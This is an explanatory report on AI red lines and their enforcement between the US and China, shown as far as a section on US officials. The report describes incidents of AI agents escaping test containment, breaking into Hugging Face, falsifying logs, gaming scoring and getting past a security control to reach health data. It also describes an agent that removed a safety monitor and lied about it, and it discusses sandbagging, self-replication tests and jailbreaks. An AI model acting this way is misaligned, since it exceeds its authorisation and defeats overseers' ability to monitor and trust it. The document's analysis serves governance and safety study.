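# Whether international AI red lines can be enforced given US and Chinese government incentives

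## What AI red lines are and what enforcing them requires

AI red lines are bans on certain behaviors by artificial intelligence systems, or certain uses of them, regardless of the benefit. Examples would include a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval and a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Most AI regulation instead lets developers sell a product once it meets set conditions.

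Since 2023, groups of scientists from China and the West have proposed red lines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Since 2025, a wider campaign has asked governments to turn such lines into an international agreement with penalties. Much of the debate is about whether the United States and China, which lead AI development, would accept such an agreement and comply with it.

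### The five Beijing red lines

The best-known list dates from 10–11 March 2024, when scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five limits and leaves room for more:

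- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
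- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is *able* to do, so a developer crosses them by building a system with the ability, even if the system never uses it. The line on power seeking limits what a system does. Several words in the lines also leave a great deal to the judgement of whoever enforces them, including how much influence is undue and how much help with a weapon is substantial, since even a chemistry textbook gives some help. The signatories knew that the list was not ready for use, and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was any meaningful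 risk of one being crossed.

About two dozen people signed. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of Berkeley also signed, as did Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. The signatories from Chinese companies were the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American AI company signed.

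Chinese officials heard the proposal but did not sign it. FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the meeting's organisers, reported in its announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads on the second day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the hosts' account of a private conversation, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Six months later, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and a founder of the dialogues, went further. He said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, but he did not name a rule that came out of them.

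### From a list to a campaign

The scientists had recommended red lines before they drew up the list. At their first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, they called for lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, as CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reported in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They specified the lines at the second meeting, in Beijing, and discussed how to enforce them at the third, in Venice in September 2024.

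IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposes requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. For the most capable models, developers would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do. The statement also calls for early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels, set short of a red line, at which closer scrutiny begins. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but developers of models above it might need independent experts to approve the safety case before they could continue training.

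The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. Its signatories said that some systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. As in Beijing, they then took the statement to senior Chinese officials.

Two months later, during the United Nations General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). It is an appeal to governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, among them 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.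 This time the signatories include individuals from American companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but no government has signed. The campaign does not endorse a particular list of red lines and leaves their definition to talks between scientists and diplomats.

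When the IDAIS scientists met again, in London in April 2026, their statement did not contain the phrase "red lines". Its English text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The signatories asked for cyber capability thresholds, fixed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. This is a smaller request than the Beijing one, and a government can more easily accept a threshold that delays a product for some months than a line that nobody may ever cross.

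### Where the deadline stands

As of late November 2026, no agreement exists and the campaign's deadline is about five weeks away. The campaign's plan for the year was more modest than its headline demand. It aimed for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement by willing states that would open negotiations.

The closest to either is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September with the endorsement of 22 leaders. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment and ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. As Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text is not binding, gives no technical thresholds,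 and was not signed by the United States or China.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework completed exactly a year later would still miss the campaign's end-of-year deadline by almost eleven months, and it need not prohibit anything. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That vote is a poor measure of support for red lines, because the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, and the European Union, which objected, already bans certain uses of AI.

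### Limits on people and limits on machines

The campaign's organisers divide red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. Limits on use prohibit people and institutions from doing certain things with an AI system, such as delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to it, using it for mass surveillance or social scoring, or sending it to kill without meaningful human control. Limits on behaviour restrict what the system itself does or could do, such as replicating without authorisation or continuing to run when its operators try to stop it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at two research institutes in Beijing, likewise want red lines to constrain both advanced AI and the "AI actors" behind it. The two categories overlap somewhat, since the organisers list help with weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour even though it also involves a person requesting that help.

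The distinction matters because penalties work on choices. A general staff can choose to obey a rule against handing launch authority to a machine. But a developer can break a limit on a system's behaviour by accident if it misjudges what the system can do, and no threat of punishment deters an honest mistake. Threats can deter carelessness, such as training a very large model without testing it or releasing one that failed the tests. This is a good reason to make developers demonstrate in advance that their systems will not cross the lines, as the Beijing signatories propose.

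### What enforcement needs

Enforcing a red line requires a definition clear enough for people to recognise a violation, a way to detect violations, and a response that violators fear. If any of these is missing, the other two do little good.

Whether inspectors can recognise a breach depends on how the red line is worded. They could test whether a system, given the opportunity, copies itself to a server its operator has not authorised, but they could not test in the same way whether it has "unduly" gained influence. The Beijing signatories partly avoided this problem by asking for registration of training runs above a set amount of computing power or capability. The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, but it is a number that two governments can interpret in the same way.

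Detecting violations requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A government can pass a law to check companies on its own soil, but it also has to check the other government, which its laws can't compel. The Venice signatories mention independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips as means of verification, and describe much of this as research still to do. The Beijing red line on deception is especially important for verification because a system that could reliably mislead its testers would defeat any check that depends on testing it, which could hide violations of the other red lines.

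Enforcement in the strict sense means responding to a violation with consequences that make breaking an agreement worse for the violator than keeping it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* outlines an arrangement in which a treaty would harmonise the rules, national governments would license systems and punish violations within their own borders, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. This covers companies that break the rules of a government willing to enforce them, but it does not settle who would punish a government that ignores violations or breaks the agreement itself. The IDAIS scientists' Beijing and Venice statements partly address this gap by proposing that a country's access to world markets depend on its compliance.

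No court or police force stands above Washington and Beijing, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing: each side keeps it because keeping it serves that side better than breaking it. A little arithmetic shows what this involves. Suppose that a secret violation would bring a government a gain *G*, that the other side would detect it with probability *p*, and that the response would then cost the violator *L*. A government that weighs only these things keeps the agreement when

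*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a violation has a one in four chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than four times as large as the gain to deter it. If the chance is one in two, the penalty only has to be more than twice the gain. Better verification can therefore substitute for harsher penalties, but no penalty works if there is no chance of detection. The potential violator must also believe that the other side would impose the penalty, even though doing so may harm that side too.

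A promise that meets these conditions is a credible commitment, meaning that others can expect the promiser to keep it because breaking it would hurt the promiser. A signature does not make a promise credible. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", IBTimes UK reported in *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. He was not speaking about AI weapons in particular, but any agreement on red lines has to solve the same problem.

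### The objection and the campaigners' reply

Sceptics of AI red lines tend to combine three separate claims: the lines come too late, they bind no government, and the US and Chinese governments do not want binding lines. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be false while the others are true.

UN talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples of a red line, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. The IDAIS scientists made the same complaint about cyberattacks in London, writing that "some damage is now likely, as preparation has lagged." Some tests and incidents suggest that AI systems have already crossed one or more of the Beijing lines.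 A late red line can still restrain future conduct, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, and a later ban does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

Max Tegmark, the MIT researcher who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made the complaint that nobody is bound. He said after the same talks that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His complaint is slightly overstated if taken literally. The campaign's organisers point to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds its parties, and to the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. The Beijing line on weapons also refers to two conventions that both the US and China have joined. But none of these instruments obliges either government to stop a company from building a system that can replicate itself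 or deceive its testers, which are the limits in dispute.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has described states as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears being the only one to show it. He was speaking in February 2026 at a summit on military AI. InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of non-binding principles, and that the United States and China did not. At the November weapons talks, the American delegation proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). The complaint about what the US and Chinese governments want is the most damaging of the three. If it is right, it largely explains the other two, because governments that wanted binding lines could have moved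 faster.

These critics' testimony is harder to dismiss because none of them opposes limits on AI. Tegmark signed the campaign's appeal, and Meyer's country had asked for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons.

The campaigners reply that red lines require very little. They describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rival governments share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross their borders. Stubb similarly argued in InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) that some safeguards would serve both American and Chinese interests, and he and Støre did not demand a slowdown in their text. The organisers add that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop they held. That is encouraging, but they list neither the American nor the Chinese government as taking part.

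The reply is most convincing for a danger such as an engineered pandemic, because neither government gains if an AI system helps a terrorist build a pathogen. It is weaker for cyberattacks and self-improving systems, where a government may see the forbidden ability as an advantage over its rival. A shared interest in having a red line also does not by itself give either government a reason to respect it when cheating looks safe. Activists in Geneva noted that most countries supported work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the countries could all agree only on two more years of talks.

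## Whether the lines have already been crossed

The complaint that red lines come too late is partly right. AI systems have very probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and one of Anthropic's models appears to cross the weapons line once someone removes its safeguards. The evidence does not show that any system has crossed the lines on replication or self-improvement. The line on power seeking is too vague to judge. Tests alone cannot show whether a system has crossed the line on deception, because a system that had crossed it would be good at passing tests.

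### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. It had meant to isolate them, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity.

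Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a United Nations scientific panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. Anthropic had a similar failure when systems it was evaluating reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access.

The Beijing line covers autonomous attacks that do serious financial or comparable harm. The Hugging Face attack was clearly autonomous. It is less clear that it did serious harm, since METR's findings cover the agents' behavior and goals but don't estimate the cost of the damage. But the line limits what a system is able to do, and agents that can break into a technology company without instructions could presumably do expensive damage there.

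OpenAI's own rating supports this reading. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. The April 2025 version of that framework reserves the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and execute a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The rating obliged OpenAI to restrict what it sold, though it may also have helped advertise the model's power.

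AI models' hacking abilities improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes models that completed half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% two years earlier. In a simulated company network, they often completed the first of several stages but rarely the later ones. Seven months after that report, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

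People who want a cyber line still disagree about where it lies. Two specialists who spoke to VOA differed on when Washington and Beijing should warn each other of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's test but might well fail Chan's.

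A narrower line would be easier to defend. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that AI must never attack nuclear command systems on its own, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled attacks on them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. None of the incidents above involved such systems, so it is not too late to draw this line, though it would not have protected Hugging Face.

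### Weapons of mass destruction

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The Beijing line has a lower bar than CB-2. It forbids a substantial increase in anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the weapons are novel. Any significant uplift is presumably also substantial, so Mythos 5 seems to cross the line when its safeguards are off.

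Safeguards can bring a model back behind a red line only if they are hard to bypass. AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested by December 2025. Jailbreaking was getting harder, at least for biology. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one model's biological safeguards and over seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. Safeguards are much easier to remove from models with published weights, because users can cheaply train the refusals away. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models.

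The evidence on novices is weaker. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. That last finding could mean only that more diligent people ask more questions and do better work.

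*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) avoids this problem by using a randomised trial. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, some with AI models and some without. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So better instructions did not clearly improve laboratory work. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5.

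The Beijing line does not specify whose ability counts. If well-resourced groups count, a frontier model without safeguards has probably crossed it. If the concern is an untrained person working alone, nobody has shown that any model has crossed it.

### Replication

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed that AI had crossed the replication line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that agents running on two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had created a separate working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively.

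The dispute over this result is about what counts as replication. The researchers had told the agents to copy themselves, and the model files were already within their reach. To escape onto the internet, an AI system would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server, pay for or seize computers powerful enough to run them, and keep the copy running while people tried to shut it down. The Beijing line prohibits the ability to copy without human approval and help. On a literal reading, the Fudan agents came fairly close to crossing it, but the experiment did not show that a system could escape.

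AISI's RepliBench benchmark covers more of the obstacles to self-replication. It separately tests whether a model can obtain weights, obtain computing power, install itself there and persist. The tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

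AISI tested the steps of replication one at a time in closed environments, often with simulated banks and cloud services, so those figures do not mean that a model can replicate in 60% of attempts. AISI does not claim that a system that passes every step could complete the whole process. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

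A low success rate per attempt does not protect against a system that can try many times. Twenty independent attempts at 13% each would give about a 94% chance of at least one success, and the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents. Real attempts would not be independent, though, since the same obstacle can stop them all.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in late 2025 AISI considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get into new computing resources and keep their access. AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Those models are now more than a year old, and agents have since got out of a test environment and into somebody else's computers, which would be a useful first step towards replication. A system would still have to take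 its weights with it and find somewhere to run them, so the line looks uncrossed on the public evidence, but models seem much closer to it than AISI found.

### Self-improvement

The same Beijing line prohibits systems that can improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and it counts the work as done under human supervision.

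OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its staff still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI attributes this year's steep improvement in its models' basic training mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports.

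Humans therefore still approve the work and help with it, and neither company has crossed the line. But the line doesn't specify how much approval or help is enough. A researcher who reads every change and a manager who signs off a month of automated work have both given "explicit approval". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises the views of 76 experts who discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London in December 2025. They thought any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. Discussing weapons, they also warned about "rubber-stamping", where a person approves a machine's decision without really reviewing it. An inspector in an AI laboratory would also find it hard to tell real review from rubber-stamping.

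Some developers want to remove the human help altogether. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Zhipu may not achieve this, but if it does, it will have crossed a line that its chief executive proposed.

### Power seeking and deception

The red line on power seeking depends on the word "unduly", which makes it hard to tell whether a breach in Australia crossed it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security control blocked it. It found a way in, took internal files and tried to write to the server, according to a Chinese state television report in 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The report says the breach was at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, while Biometric Update says the target was Medicare's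 statistics portal and adds that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data.

The agent gained access that nobody had given it, which is a kind of power, though it seems to have sought the access only to finish its assignment. The red line does not define "undue," so it is unclear whether this gain in power qualifies. Participants at the London meeting discussed a more concrete rule, which would deny advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud-computing services. Inspectors could check compliance with that rule far more easily, although capable models might still evade it by exploiting flaws or persuading people to act for them. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered the Australian breach.

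AI systems have behaved dishonestly in several incidents. The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

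Of these, the shelved model is the weakest evidence of deception, because a system can exceed its authority openly, and OpenAI's testers noticed that this one did. The Beijing line applies only to systems that can mislead their designers or regulators "consistently", and a lie that the designers caught shows that the system will try to deceive but failed that time.

Tests can therefore catch only clumsy deception. AISI looks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation, and in late 2025 it found only limited evidence of this outside controlled settings. That is mildly encouraging, but it will become less so if models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that to happen, and expects current auditing methods to become less reliable. For now nobody can say that a system has crossed this line, though clean test results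 would not prove that none has.

### Levels of response instead of a single line

One way to deal with vague red lines is to replace them with graded responses. Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He proposed a system in which the response would become stronger or weaker as the risk changed, the Korean journalist 최 reported from Beijing in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

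Liu wants the United States and China to agree first on a common vocabulary. They would decide how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not need to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy.

Levels suit self-improvement particularly well. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26% to 50%, a graded system could require more human review without proof that the company had crossed an absolute limit. Governments could also act on a small danger before it became a large one. The IDAIS scientists made a similar proposal for early-warning thresholds in Venice.

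But Liu's scheme still requires drawing lines. The point at which a developer must stop training is a red line, whatever the two governments call it, and every lower level needs its own boundary, which gives them more to argue about. A graded system also makes it easier to answer a serious violation with a mild response, which appeals to a government that would rather not confront its rival. Liu's colleague at CICIR, Li Yan, takes a different position. *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 雙方為何需建立安全紅線？*, an essay published under her own name, allows for a multilateral framework that draws "red lines", though hers would limit how intensely countries compete.

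### Limits based on perplexity

In an essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki asked AI developers to agree on numerical limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let *q*₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *q*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* tokens. The log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

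*H* = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is e raised to the power *H*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

With the essay, OpenAI published its own scores on text held back from training. The Vanguard USA describes that text as drawn from the company's internal code. The perplexities in the third column are calculated from the published figures, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

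| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model set to work on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

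Pachocki also reports that "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. A limit based on perplexity would have an advantage over one based on training compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, which gradually loosens a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would account for those improvements. Developers can also measure perplexity on the underlying model before they turn it into a product.

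However, the score reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the effects of the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant or agent. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

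Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests on its own data. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring per byte of text instead, which would remove the problem of differing tokens. Comparing a Chinese developer's score would still require test data that both sides trusted and neither had trained on.

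A score also doesn't show what a model can do. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and OpenAI does not know which will appear at 0.68. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger gains in ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can mislead even as a measure of quality, because it does not always favour the more accurate of two models.

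A binding limit would also give companies a reason to score badly on the test, although they normally want to score well. A company could lower its score by training on less of the kind of text in the test, and still build a model that was dangerous in other ways.

Pachocki did not propose a value or a date for the first limit. The proposal also does not say who would verify that a developer had reached the safety milestone, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Governments might one day use his measurement in a red line, and it would work better as a trigger for closer testing than as proof that a model is safe or dangerous.

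### What a line can do after a crossing

A red line can still restrain other systems after one system has crossed it. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so many developers may later be able to build a model with an ability that only OpenAI's have today. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before malicious users can get hold of an ability. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer, giving software companies time to repair flaws and hospitals time to prepare for attacks.

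Doing this means changing the rule from "no system may have this ability" to one about who may use such a system and on what conditions. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia proposes something similar for cyber, in which developers would notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risk and give different users different levels of access. Developers can also still withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. In June, after a US government directive about foreign users, Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone for 18 days.

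Incidents can also help sharpen the lines. The Future Society argues that they supply evidence for refining a threshold and for acting together once a system has crossed it. Drafters of a new cyber line would know from the Hugging Face incident, for example, to cover attacks during testing as well as attacks by finished products, and large groups of agents as well as single systems.

Incidents are a poor guide to whether governments would obey such lines. Those described here all involve American companies, and they are public because a company or a victim disclosed them. The Australian breach happened in June, and the prime minister confirmed it in September. If Chinese developers, or military laboratories in either country, have had similar accidents, outsiders may not know. The known breaches were also failures of containment during testing, according to Biometric Update, so they mostly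 show how careful developers are, not what a government would do if it had promised restraint and saw a chance to cheat.

A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous to the public and useful to an intelligence agency for the same reason. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra gave regulators a reason to want a limit, but also gave the US and Chinese governments a better idea of what they would give up by accepting one.

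## What the United States government gains and loses by restraint

The US government has so far acted as though it would lose more than it would gain from binding limits on its own AI companies. It has accepted much larger losses to keep computing power away from Chinese companies than to limit what American companies build. But it has stopped an American company when officials saw an immediate security threat, so it does not oppose every kind of restraint.

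An action that loses money, annoys an ally or gives up a bargaining chip is better evidence of what a government would do than a speech, since governments rarely accept a loss for something they don't want. Speeches usually require little sacrifice. President Trump spoke favorably of AI guardrails in an interview on 6 November 2026 and rejected international ones 13 days later, and he lost nothing by either statement.

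### What officials have said

On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He also said he did not want to do anything that might destroy its potential, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

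The US had held this position for some time. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration described a race for global dominance and told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) described the same refusal when Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a world AI organisation at the previous APEC summit, which Trump skipped.

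The administration does support some safety measures. The Action Plan also asked the government to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, which two of the Beijing red lines cover. In September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He and his officials seem to object mainly to other countries writing rules for American companies.

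Trump made the friendliest remark about guardrails in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they did not leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly added that China had no guardrails; Beijing does regulate its AI companies.

The remark doesn't suggest much interest in red lines. In the same interview, Trump said the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). Asked what one thing he would like to work on with Democrats, he chose immigration, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). In September he had posted that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails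 as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

### The fear of falling behind

Trump has said that the AI race will probably have only one winner, either the United States or China. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in December 2025 that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it, according to Report's *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025). In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article from Senator Jim Banks's office.

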